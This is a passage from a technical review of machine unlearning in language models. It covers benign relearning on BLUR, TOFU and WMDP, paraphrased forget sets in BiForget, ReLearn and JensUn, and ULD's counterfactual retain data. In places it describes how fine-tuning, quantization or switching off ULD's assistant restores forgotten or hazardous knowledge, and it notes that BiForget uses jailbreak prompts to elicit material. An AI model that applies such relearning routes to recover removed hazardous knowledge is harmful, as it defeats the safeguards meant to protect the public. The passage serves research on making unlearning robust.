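Researchers usually attributed benign relearning to the topic of the relearning data, based mainly on evidence from *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that sorts this data into three levels of relevance. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the high level is text about the character, the medium level is text about wizards and magic, and the low level is Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The benchmark uses the same levels for WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, and RWKU, which covers famous people. It omits relearning on TOFU because Hu and colleagues found levels of relevance hard to define for invented authors.

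The table shows the ROUGE-L overlap between each model's answers to the forget questions and the original model's answers, so a higher score means more recovery.

| Benchmark and method | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
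| WMDP, NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |

On Harry Potter and WMDP, more relevant text led to more recovery. But on RWKU, text about car brands did about as well as text about films and celebrities, and Lorem Ipsum lowered the score. Hu and colleagues write only that recovery "seems to be correlated" with relevance. Yoon and colleagues attribute to them the stronger claim that topic is the dominant factor.

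Yoon and colleagues object that the three sets differ in size. BLUR measures recovery after one pass through each set, so a larger set gets more training steps. Recovery also fluctuates during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. They repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for every set (9 on WMDP, 30 on Harry Potter and 4 on RWKU) and recorded the peak recovery. The high-relevance text lost most of its advantage, and on Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other sets.

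That is a serious problem for the topic explanation, though not for every row of the table. On WMDP, the high and medium sets received equal numbers of steps even under BLUR's rule, so unequal training cannot explain the gap between them. The only objection to that comparison is that the measurements fluctuate. Taking the best of many noisy measurements is reasonable for judging how much damage an attacker could do, but it also gives weak data more chances to produce a good result by chance.

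Syntax does not explain the BLUR results well either. All nine relearning sets score between 0.177 and 0.225 on edit-distance similarity, and Lorem Ipsum, which is not English, scores 0.177 to 0.188. Unrelated strings would probably score about this much just from sharing an alphabet. Yoon and colleagues correctly point out that the Harry Potter sets have similar scores and similar recovery, but differences of one or two hundredths are too small to support much of an argument, especially compared with the 0.22 gap between the two TOFU sets.

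#### Tests beyond TOFU

Facts that a model learned in pretraining make a harder test than facts about invented authors. Yoon and colleagues chose ten trivia questions about Harry Potter, such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?", and compared BLUR's text about the character with questions of the same form about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and others. The text about Harry restored little, even though it at least partly answers five of the ten questions. The questions about other characters raised scores sharply, sometimes above the original model's.

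Those highest scores are suspect, because a model cannot recover more than it lost. The model was the base version of Llama-2-7B, which was not trained as a chatbot, and GPT-4o graded how well each reply answered its question. Training on questions and answers, unlike training on prose, would improve such replies even if there were no unlearning to undo. Some of the effect probably comes from the model learning to answer questions.

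The WMDP test avoids this problem but doesn't separate syntax from topic. The target was a passage from a review article on two enzymes, ACE and ACE2. One relearning set copied the passage's sentences but replaced the answers with absurd words, so that the enzymes became "caravans" and a family of proteins became "stalactites". The other set copied the form of the five test questions. The altered passage restored almost everything the model had unlearned after about 24 steps, while the copied questions restored much less. Yoon and colleagues conclude that relearning depends on similarity to the unlearned text, not to the test questions. The result rules out simple practice at the test format as the explanation. But the altered passage still names ACE and keeps much of the original vocabulary, so it shares the original's topic as well as its syntax.

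#### Later work on why facts return

No published reply seems to contest the TOFU result. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, cite it without dispute, and their figures support half of it, showing that data with neither the topic nor the form of the forget set restores very little. They unlearned the 1 per cent split of TOFU (two authors) from Qwen3-4B, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 general instructions. Fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L on the forget set only from 20.0 to 21.6 in the model unlearned with GradDiff, and from 19.0 to 19.2 in the one unlearned with NPO.

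The other half, that topic hardly matters, fares worse. Li and colleagues also retrained their models on a tenth of the forget set, about four questions, and tested them on the rest, which concerns the same two authors. The outcome depended on the unlearning method:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 19.0 | 18.8 |
| GradDiff | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 89.1 |

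The model had scored 92.2 before unlearning. A score of 44.8 could mostly reflect restored phrasing, since retrained reference models score around 40 on TOFU without knowing any of the facts, but 89.1 is too high to explain that way. After RMU, a handful of questions about the same authors brought back nearly everything, including the facts. Yoon and colleagues tested same-author data only after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they do limit how widely the syntax explanation applies.

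Theories of relearning leave room for both explanations. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes benign relearning to how strongly the model's gradients couple the new data to the knowledge that unlearning left in place. Text on a related topic can be strongly coupled to that knowledge, and according to measurements on TOFU, a question of the same form can be too. The theory covers gradient ascent and NPO but not RMU. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes the problem to neurons that learn to suppress the display of a fact while the fact itself stays intact. This explanation does not depend on wording. Even after the work on syntax, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the basic mechanism as poorly understood.

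## How is a paraphrased forget set made, and when does it help?

Yoon and colleagues reworded about ten name questions, few enough to check by hand. A deletion request can cover hundreds of facts, so developers have a language model write the paraphrases and need a way to catch bad ones. The published pipelines differ, but together they cover six steps: split the target into single facts, choose the kinds of variant, generate the variants, check their meaning, remove near-copies, and keep the training and test wordings separate.

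### Building the set

The recorded answer to the Kuwait City question contains a birthplace, a date and a name. The question already gives the place and date, so the model only needs to forget the name. Someone has to decide which facts the model should forget before judging whether a paraphrase that leaves out the date is faulty. This is harder with longer texts, because a rewrite can drop one of several facts without anyone noticing.

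Some requests name a topic instead of listing facts. For those, *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents *BiForget*, which asks the model that is about to unlearn to list characters or concepts from the topic, then questions it about each one. It also uses jailbreak prompts and searches for text to which the model gives unusually high probability, which may bring out material that plain questions miss. When a request does list its statements, as TOFU does, *BiForget* rephrases each statement and keeps the original beside it.

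The next choice is what kinds of variant to write. These examples are made up:

| Kind | Example | Tokens the forget loss acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Which author came into the world in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956? | The name |
| Fill-in-the-blank | The author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956 is called ___ | The name |
| Added context | I'm cataloguing a library. What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956? | The name |
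| Reversed question | Where and when was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | The place and date |

If a forget set contains only rewordings, other question formats can still draw out the fact. Ye and colleagues found much weaker forgetting on multiple-choice and spelled-out answers than on plain questions. Reversed questions need care because the loss covers only the answer. Training on the reversed question in the table suppresses the answer "Kuwait City" but not the name, so it removes a different fact, which the request may not cover.

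Then something has to write the variants. BiForget uses the target model itself, and Xu, Du and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the data to forget, $q$ the distribution of the generated data, and $g$ the average loss gradient on each. If similar texts produce similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g(q)-g(p_f)\rVert \le L\,W_1(q,p_f),$$

where $L$ is a constant and $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They assume that the target model's text lies closer to $p_f$ than another model's text does, and conclude that its gradient is closer too. That does not follow: a lower ceiling on an error doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

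Their measurements modestly support the idea. On Harry Potter, the target model's text lay 14.9 units from the centre of the topic in a two-dimensional projection, compared with 18.0 for Llama-3-8B and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-14B, but the first figure had a standard deviation of 2.8 across random seeds. On cybersecurity, which the target model knew less well, its text lay much farther from the topic than the official forget set did. Rewording a sentence already in the prompt takes less knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues got nearly equal results from GPT-4o and a small open model, so the choice of generator probably matters little for paraphrases.

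Paraphrases can change the fact, whoever writes them. The date 08/09/1956 could mean 8 September or 9 August, and a generator that spells out the month has to pick one. Gradient ascent on a faulty paraphrase lowers the probability of an answer to some other question, which wastes a training step and may also damage knowledge that was meant to be kept.

Near-copies are less harmful but still distort the set. Ten versions that differ by a comma work like ten repetitions of the original, giving one wording more weight without adding another. Yoon and colleagues filtered theirs by edit distance, as part of syntactic diversification. BiForget has a stopping rule instead. It computes the average distance between the sentence embeddings $h_i$ of all $n$ texts,

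$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\bigr),$$

and stops when $D$ changes by less than 0.001 between two checks. On TOFU, $D$ often settles within one round, which yields a single rephrasing per statement. Xu, Du and colleagues explain that swapping synonyms hardly changes a sentence's meaning. But an average over pairs settles down for any generator that keeps sampling in the same way, including one that can only swap synonyms. So the rule detects a generator with nothing new to offer, which is not the same as a set that covers the fact.

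Using different models to write the training and test paraphrases keeps a familiar style from inflating the test scores. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), Phi-4-mini writes the training paraphrases, and three other small models write 15 test paraphrases per question. The separation isn't perfect, since all four models get the same prompt and one of the test writers, Phi-3.5-mini, is an older model from the same family as Phi-4-mini.

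### ReLearn from question to loss

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes most of these steps but then trains the model to give a vague answer, rather than lowering the probability of the true one.

For each forget question, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, writes four variants. The printed example asks for the email address of Isabella Marquez, an invented person:

- The simple variant opens with "Can you tell me" instead of "What is".
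- The context variant asks for the address of her professional account at XYZ Corporation.
- The noise variant has spelling mistakes.
- The logical variant asks what contact information she has that includes her email address.

Two of these variants are faulty. Nothing in the original links Marquez to XYZ Corporation, so the context variant asks about a different address. The prompt for logical variants is meant to produce a reversed question, but the printed example isn't reversed. ReLearn checks the new answers but not the new questions. The harm is limited here because a vague answer isn't false for any of the variants, but pairing the same questions with the true answer would be risky under gradient ascent.

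DeepSeek-V3 then writes a new answer for each variant. The answer must leave out the sensitive details, fit the question and introduce no new private information, since a generator that avoids one address may invent another. A language model reasons through each answer and sends it back for rewriting if it finds a privacy risk. The printed instructions for this check treat names, birth dates and awards as public, and parents' names, email addresses and home addresses as private, so an answer that revealed the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti would pass. On TOFU, the protection therefore has to come from the earlier instruction to leave out names, dates and places. That protection can fail too, as when one of the vague answers reveals that Marquez's email follows a standard format based on her name, which is most of the information needed to guess it.

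To keep the training from attaching to the question-and-answer format, ReLearn also cuts each vague answer in two and trains the model to complete the first half. It then adds an equal amount of generic data, with questions from WikiQA and a chatbot dataset. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_f \cup D_g}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_0)\bigr].$$

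Here $\tilde D_f$ holds the variants with their vague answers, $D_g$ the generic data and $D_r$ the retain set. The first part trains the model on the vague answers and the generic data, the second is ordinary training on the retain set, and the third is a KL retain term. No part directly lowers the probability of the true answer, which falls only because the vague answers become more likely and the probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one.

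The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU's 10 per cent split and on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of private details about invented people. An answer counts as forgotten if it contradicts the reference answer or contains less than 30 per cent of the reference answer's key details. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | KnowUnDo forgotten | KnowUnDo retained | TOFU forgotten | TOFU retained | Fluency on TOFU forget questions |
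|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 3.76 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 |

This definition counts gibberish as forgetting, so the perfect scores went to models that can no longer write a sentence. ReLearn forgets somewhat less but keeps far more. Its score of 0.98 on TOFU overstates retention because it was tested on the same retain questions used in training. KnowUnDo has a separate test set, so ReLearn's 0.74 there better measures what the model kept.

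ReLearn's forgetting also persisted when Xu, Zhao and colleagues converted the weights to a less precise number format, while gradient ascent lost 9.7 per cent of its forgetting score and NPO lost 18.2 per cent. Before the conversion, one model unlearned with gradient ascent completed a sentence about a fictional man's home with only the word "at", but afterwards it gave his street address.

We don't know how much of this comes from the paraphrases. ReLearn differs from NPO in its question variants, vague answers, sentence completions, generic data and combination of two retain terms. Xu, Zhao and colleagues vary only the generic data. Halving its share lowered ROUGE-L on retained knowledge from 0.68 to 0.61 and left forgetting almost unchanged. Training on vague answers to the original questions alone would show how much forgetting is lost on new wordings without the paraphrases. This experiment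 would be cheap, since generating the data cost about $0.42 per benchmark. Ji and colleagues did ablate their added data, and the next section covers their results.

### Adding wordings or swapping them

BiForget gives a more direct comparison because Xu, Du and colleagues ran the same five unlearning methods on both TOFU's official forget set and the enlarged one. The table shows forget quality for a Llama-3.1-8B model before and after the enlargement. OBLIVIATE is an earlier method by several of the same researchers.

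| Method | 1 per cent split | 5 per cent split | 10 per cent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.07 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

All 15 scores rise, which is the best evidence that adding paraphrases helps a range of methods and not just gradient ascent. Model utility changes by at most 0.02, except under gradient ascent on the two larger splits, where it rises from 0 to about 0.1.

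Most of the gains are small, though. Forget quality is a p-value, and on 40 questions a rise from 0.03 to 0.13 means the largest gap between the two curves shrank from about 0.32 to 0.26, or by two or three questions. The only large gain is from 0.08 to 0.92, and the same method scored 0.81 on the 10 per cent split without any paraphrases. Gradient ascent also ends up level with RMU on the 5 and 10 per cent splits, even though it leaves the model nearly useless and RMU does almost no damage.

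The comparison has other gaps. Forget quality is computed from paraphrased answers, which may favour training on paraphrases. The enlarged set also has about twice as many examples, so training makes about twice as many updates if the number of epochs stays the same. A run that repeated the original examples would have shown how much the extra updates contribute. The TOFU scores also do not include a test on reworded questions, although failure on new wordings is the weakness that paraphrases should fix.

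By contrast, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, seem to show that rewording makes hardly any difference. They studied unlearning with incomplete or machine-written forget data, and had the target model rewrite every passage of the WMDP biosecurity forget set. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 63.9 per cent to 32.3 per cent with the original passages and 31.4 per cent with the rewrites. General knowledge also stayed level. With NPO, accuracy was 26.0 per cent for the originals and 27.7 per cent or less for lightly watermarked rewrites, which carry a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words.

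But these rewrites replaced the originals, so each passage still appeared in only one wording. A paraphrased forget set includes the original along with its rewrites. The experiment found that one wording works as well as another, but it didn't test whether several work better than one. The test questions were multiple-choice items that resembled neither version, so neither had an advantage.

There is also less need for paraphrases on WMDP, because scientific articles don't share a template the way TOFU's name questions do. RMU acts on hidden activations, so it should depend less on the wording of any one sentence.

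The rewrites kept 94.5 per cent of the important biological terms, so Wang and colleagues' data cannot show whether unlearning follows deep meaning, as they conclude, or shallow word patterns. Unlearning on those terms alone worked about as well as using the full text, which suggests that much of the effect comes from vocabulary. Unlearning on the rewrites removed largely the same knowledge as unlearning on the original text. The sets of questions that the two models got wrong overlapped by more than 93 per cent, whereas unrelated errors at this accuracy would overlap by about half.

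On the Harry Potter books, however, rewriting the forget set did more damage to retained knowledge. NPO removed the target knowledge with either version, but retained knowledge fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with the original text and to 50.7 with the rewrites, a drop about two-thirds larger. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of utility as minimal, which fits the masked and watermarked versions better than the plain rewrites.

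### The same paraphrases under different losses

Singh and colleagues gave every unlearning method the same five training paraphrases per question. Their dataset, LPF (Less Prominent Facts), has 100 forget questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The model already knows these facts from pretraining, so it doesn't need to be trained on invented ones first.

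Their scoring is strict. Each question appears in 15 new wordings, and each wording appears both alone and after three retain questions with their answers, which may encourage the model to respond. Another language model judges the replies. If $V_i$ is the set of prompts for fact $i$ and $c(v)$ is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$J_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{v\in V_i} c(v).$$

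One correct reply is enough for a fact to count as remembered. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B scored 76 per cent.

Paraphrases do not make up for a poor choice of loss. All the methods used the same paraphrases, but their scores after unlearning ranged from 0 to 32 per cent. DPO and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, both ended at 32, RMU at 12 and NPO at 6. Gradient ascent reached 0 by destroying the model. *JensUn*, the method Singh and colleagues propose, also reached 0 but kept 56.0 per cent accuracy on retained questions, compared with 60.1 before unlearning.

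JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea", using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions. If the model gives probability $q$ to the next token of "No idea", the size of the gradient at the output is $2(1-q)$ for the usual KL loss and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JensUn's. At $q=0.01$, these are 1.98 and 0.05. The KL loss therefore has its largest gradient at the start of training, when the retain loss is still zero and doesn't counteract it. JensUn's gradient starts small, which gives the retain loss time to take effect.

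Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on unrelated data or on the retain set. The figures are worst-case accuracy on the forget questions, in per cent.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL loss | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, twice as many steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

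These results don't fit the template explanation well. A language model wrote the retain questions in the style of the forget questions, so the retain set is close to a same-form set. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget questions stopped same-form training from restoring any names. Here, GradDiff used five paraphrases of every question but still lost about two-thirds of what it had gained. Unrelated data did almost as much damage as the retain set, so similar form cannot have been the main cause.

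Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. TOFU's fictional authors exist only in the fine-tuning data, while web text has probably described the Salem trials in many ways, and a few paraphrases may not cover everything the model learned from it. Yoon and colleagues also filtered out similar paraphrases and tested fewer prompts per fact. Still, anyone who unlearns real facts with GradDiff should not count on paraphrases to prevent relearning.

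The September 2025 version of *Unlearning That Lasts* also reports runs without training paraphrases, in which forgetting was broadly similar. That is the most direct evidence against needing them, but it may not hold for other losses. JensUn trains the model to give the same short reply to every forget question, which the model can easily extend to new wordings. The model could also give that reply to questions it should still answer, but in JensUn's main run, which used paraphrases, only 4.2 per cent of 4,000 answers to retained questions were refusals or broken text. Gradient ascent and NPO provide no replacement answer to extend, so they have more to gain from training on several wordings.

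### Paraphrases in the original training data

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning was more effective when paraphrases were used earlier, in the data from which the model first learned the facts. A plausible reason is that a model trained on many wordings of a fact ties it to the subject rather than to one particular sentence, so suppressing the fact in one wording also weakens it in others.

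This effect is separate from that of a paraphrased forget set. It depends on how the model originally stored the fact, which a developer who receives a deletion request can no longer change. It also affects how to interpret benchmarks. TOFU models learn each fact from a fixed question and answer, so forgetting may carry over to new wordings less well than it would for facts that appear all over the web. Paraphrased forget sets could then look more useful on TOFU than they would be elsewhere. An experimenter who adds paraphrases to both the original training data and the forget set cannot tell which addition made the difference.

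## Why give the forget questions wrong answers and put them on the retain side?

Paraphrases change the wording around a fact but keep the true answer. In 2024, Ji and colleagues published a method called *Unlearning from Logit Difference* (ULD), which also adds examples with false answers. Their paper seems to contain the only published experiment that tests paraphrased forget data and counterfactual retain data both separately and together. The scores are dated because the models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct, are from 2023, but the reasoning behind the data doesn't depend on those models.

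### Learning the forget data in order to subtract it

ULD leaves the main model's weights alone. It trains an assistant model to remember the forget data and nothing else, then uses the assistant to correct the main model's output. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $z$ be the main model's logit and $z_a$ the assistant's, and let $p$ and $p_a$ be the matching probabilities. Then

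$$z_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=z(y\mid x)-\alpha\,z_a(y\mid x), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\propto\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_a(y\mid x)^{\alpha}},$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a candidate for the next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. When the text calls for Al-Kuwaiti's name, both models favour "Basil", so the division makes it less likely. On a question about a retained author, an ideal assistant gives every token the same probability, and dividing by a constant changes nothing.

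The assistant consists of the first 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers plus its output layer. These weights stay frozen, and training only adjusts about 20 million parameters in small added matrices (LoRA). Ji and colleagues report that this takes less than a third of the training time of NPO, the fastest baseline that forgot comparably well. After training, however, the assistant has to run alongside the main model for every token. The operator also has to keep a model that has memorised the data someone asked to delete, and anyone who switches the assistant off gets the facts back.

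The assistant's training reverses the usual objective:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{D'_f}\bigl[-\log p_a(y\mid x)\bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D'_r}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log p_a(v\mid x)\Bigr].$$

$\phi$ is the assistant's parameters, $D'_f$ and $D'_r$ are the enlarged forget and retain sets, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The left term is the ordinary training loss on the correct answers. The right term is smallest when the assistant spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, whatever token comes next in the retain text. Ji and colleagues call this loss "remember+uniform" in their code.

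Both loss terms have a minimum, so training can't diverge as it does in gradient ascent. Ji and colleagues also argue that this setup needs a much less representative retain set, because an assistant that has never learned anything outside the forget set needs little training to stay that way. The argument is good, but the assistant isn't quite blank, since it starts from the main model's first layers.

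### Making the two sets

To build the forget side for TOFU, Ji and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to paraphrase each question and each answer separately, without changing the meaning. This produced two reworded versions of every question-answer pair.

For the retain side, the prompt contained the question with its true answer and asked for a changed answer that could serve as a wrong option in a multiple-choice test. Each question got two such answers, and its own wording stayed the same. On the 10 per cent split, the sets grew as follows:

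| Set | Original examples | Added examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | 400 questions about the forgotten authors | 800 paraphrased pairs | 1,200 |
| Retain | 400 questions about other authors | 800 forget questions with false answers | 1,200 |

The smaller splits also tripled, from 40 to 120 examples per set on the 1 per cent split and from 200 to 600 on the 5 per cent split.

Ji and colleagues don't describe checking what GPT-3.5 wrote. The prompt for false answers doesn't specify which detail to change, and many TOFU answers contain several. If GPT-3.5 had changed the date in the Kuwait City answer and kept the name, the true name would have ended up on the retain side. Asking for a wrong multiple-choice option makes this mistake unlikely for a question about a name, but it is more likely for an answer that lists three books and a prize.

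### One token with two targets

Suppose the forget set contains the recorded answer to the Kuwait City question, and the retain set contains the same sentence with the name Faisal Nasser Al-Rashidi. The two examples are identical until the name starts. At every token before the name, including the first token of the answer, the forget loss rewards only the recorded token, while the retain loss rewards spreading probability evenly over all tokens.

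Ji and colleagues do not work out how this conflict ends, but an idealised version has an exact solution. Assume that the two examples occur equally often, that the assistant can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Assume also that "Basil" is a single token. At the start of the name, the assistant then minimises

$$-\log p_a(\text{Basil})-\frac{\beta}{V}\sum_v\log p_a(v),$$

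and the best it can do is to give each token its share of the total weight:

$$p_a(\text{Basil})=\frac{1+\beta/V}{1+\beta},\qquad p_a(v)=\frac{\beta/V}{1+\beta}\ \text{ for any other token}.$$

The retain weight $\beta$ was 6.5 and Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, so "Basil" gets a probability of about 0.133 and every other token about 0.00003, a lead of about 8.5 in log-probability. The subtraction weight $\alpha$ was 0.75 on TOFU, so subtraction reduces the main model's log-probability lead for "Basil" over any other token by about 6.4, which divides its odds against that token by about 590. If the main model gave "Basil" 98 per cent and another name 1 per cent, the other name would end up about six times as likely as the true one.

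True and false answers are only roughly equal in frequency, but this barely affects the result. Each original question has one true answer and two false ones, which would lower the 6.4 to 5.9. If the assistant treats the paraphrased questions as the same context, there are three true answers to two false ones, and the figure rises to 6.7.

The false answer weakens the assistant's signal but leaves it strong enough to displace the name. Without a false answer, nothing limits the assistant's confidence. If it gave "Basil" 99.9 per cent and spread the rest evenly, the lead would be 17.3, and subtraction would cut the odds by a factor of more than 400,000. The assistant learns the stock phrasing along with the name, so the odds of "The full name of the author" would fall by the same factor. That would suppress almost any phrase, even a well-established one that can survive a factor of 590.

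In practice the remaining probability wouldn't be evenly spread either, because the forget loss doesn't constrain how the assistant ranks the wrong tokens. The assistant could give one wrong token a log-probability of −15 and another −25. Subtraction would then boost the second by 7.5 relative to the first, which is one way to get gibberish. The even target on the retain side removes these arbitrary differences.

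After the names diverge, the two targets no longer conflict. Only the false example continues past "Faisal", so the assistant's optimal output there is a uniform distribution, with probability 1/32,000 for each token. By then the unlearned model has usually begun a false name of its own. If the assistant has learned to give a uniform distribution after any false name, the main model can finish the sentence without interference. The assistant can also become very confident about "Mahfouz" after "Basil", because only the true example continues past that name.

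A real assistant has limited capacity and stops training after ten epochs. The calculation also leaves out the filter that Ji and colleagues apply to candidate tokens to prevent errors from the subtraction. It can suggest what each kind of example contributes, but not how large the effect will be.

### What each addition changed

With both additions, ULD reached a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's 1 per cent split, 0.73 on the 5 per cent split and 0.52 on the 10 per cent split. Model utility stayed at 0.62, its value before unlearning, on all three. The advertised utility loss of "0%" is accurate but makes the result look better than it is, because ROUGE-L on the retained authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9 on the largest split. Model utility is a harmonic mean of nine numbers, so it changes little when one of them drops but remains high.

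The ablation on the 10 per cent split trained the assistant with and without each addition.

| Data added for the assistant | Forget quality | Forget ROUGE-L | Model utility | Retain ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.7 | 0.53 | 34.1 |
| False answers only | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 43.8 | 0.63 | 84.1 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.51 | 12.7 | 0.55 | 72.3 |
| Both | 0.52 | 42.4 | 0.62 | 86.4 |
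| Reference model | 1.0 | 39.8 | 0.62 | 98.2 |

The improvement in forget quality came entirely from the paraphrases, not the false answers. The p-values make the improvement look larger than it is, but it is still large. The biggest gap between the two truth-ratio curves shrank from about 0.21 to about 0.06.

Some of that improvement probably comes from how the truth ratio is calculated. It uses the probability of a *paraphrased* true answer. An assistant trained only on the recorded answer may not give the paraphrase a high probability, in which case subtraction leaves the paraphrase likely. Training the assistant on reworded answers fixes this. The model then forgets another wording of the answer, which has some value. But forget ROUGE-L, which compares the model's output with the recorded answer, stayed within two points when the paraphrases were added. Ji and colleagues did not test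 reworded questions, so the ablation can't show whether the paraphrases made forgetting carry over to them.

Adding paraphrases also tripled the size of the forget set. If an epoch is one pass through that set, as is usual on TOFU, ten epochs at 32 examples per update means about 375 updates instead of 125. Ji and colleagues credit the paraphrases with helping the assistant learn the forgotten facts, but the extra updates could also have helped. A run that repeated each original pair three times would have separated the two effects.

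False answers had their largest effect on phrasing, raising forget ROUGE-L from about 13 to about 43, close to the reference model's 39.8. The model could again write the sentence around the fact, as the token-level calculation suggests. When asked for memorable books by the invented author Takashi Nakamura, the ULD model with both additions listed *The Embedded Eclipse*, *Kaleidoscope City* and *Radiant Railways*, none of which is in the recorded answer.

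The reply also shows a limit of ROUGE-L as evidence. The ULD model wrote that Nakamura "has penned memorable tomes like" these titles, and the original model had written "has authored memorable tomes like". The reference model instead began with "Certainly, some of Takashi Nakamura's most memorable titles include". So part of the ULD model's overlap comes from the deleted text, since a model that had never seen that text would be unlikely to reproduce its wording.

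Paraphrases alone also helped retention, raising ROUGE-L on the retained authors from 34.1 to 72.3, so the effects of the two augmentations overlap. One plausible reason is that varied wording weakens the assistant's tendency to score TOFU's stock phrases highly after any TOFU question. An assistant trained on a single wording learns this tendency, and subtraction then removes those phrases from answers about every author.

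Yet utility only rose from 0.53 to 0.55. If the ROUGE-L in the table is the one used in the utility score, its rise alone should have brought utility to about 0.58, so some of the other eight numbers in the score must have got worse. By the same arithmetic, the ROUGE-L rise with false answers should have brought utility to about 0.59, but it reached 0.63, so the false answers must have improved some of the other numbers too.

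These results come from single runs, and Ji and colleagues say in the NeurIPS checklist that they lacked the resources to do enough runs for a significance test. The first version of their paper gives ULD's forget quality on this split as 0.48 in the main results and 0.52 in the ablation, so a difference of 0.04 means little, but the differences that matter here are far larger.

### How can a false answer protect a different question?

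According to Ji and colleagues, the false answers stop the assistant from always giving the original answer to questions of similar form about something else. For example, the assistant shouldn't answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" to the question about the author born in Taipei.

The false examples can't teach this directly, because they keep the forget question unchanged. The assistant is trained on the Kuwait City question with a true name and again with a false one, and neither example is about Taipei. The ordinary retain set could teach it, as it contains 400 questions about other authors, also with a flat target.

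In the final version of the paper, Ji and colleagues kept both additions and removed the ordinary retain questions in steps, until only the false answers were left on the retain side. Utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, whereas removing the false answers and keeping the ordinary questions had lowered it to 0.55. So wrong answers about the forgotten authors protected the model's other knowledge better than real questions about other authors did. The comparison isn't quite even, since there were 800 false answers and only 400 ordinary questions, but it goes against the stated explanation.

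The limit on the assistant's confidence is a better explanation. Suppose half of the lead the assistant learns on the Kuwait City question spills over to the Taipei question. With false answers, the spillover is about 4.3, and subtraction removes about 3.2 from the main model's preference on the Taipei question. Without them, a lead of 17.3 spills over as 8.7, and subtraction removes 6.5. The main model knows Hsiao Yun-Hwa's name well and can absorb the smaller loss more easily. On this account, a false answer protects other questions by making the assistant less extreme on its own question, and it needn't mention anyone else. No one has measured this spillover, so the explanation is still a guess, though it fits the ablation.

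In an appendix, Ji and colleagues say the false answers mark the "boundary" of the forget knowledge, so that the assistant doesn't also learn neighbouring facts. That is closer to what the examples contain, if the boundary is between true and false answers to a question. The examples don't mark where one author's facts end and another's begin.

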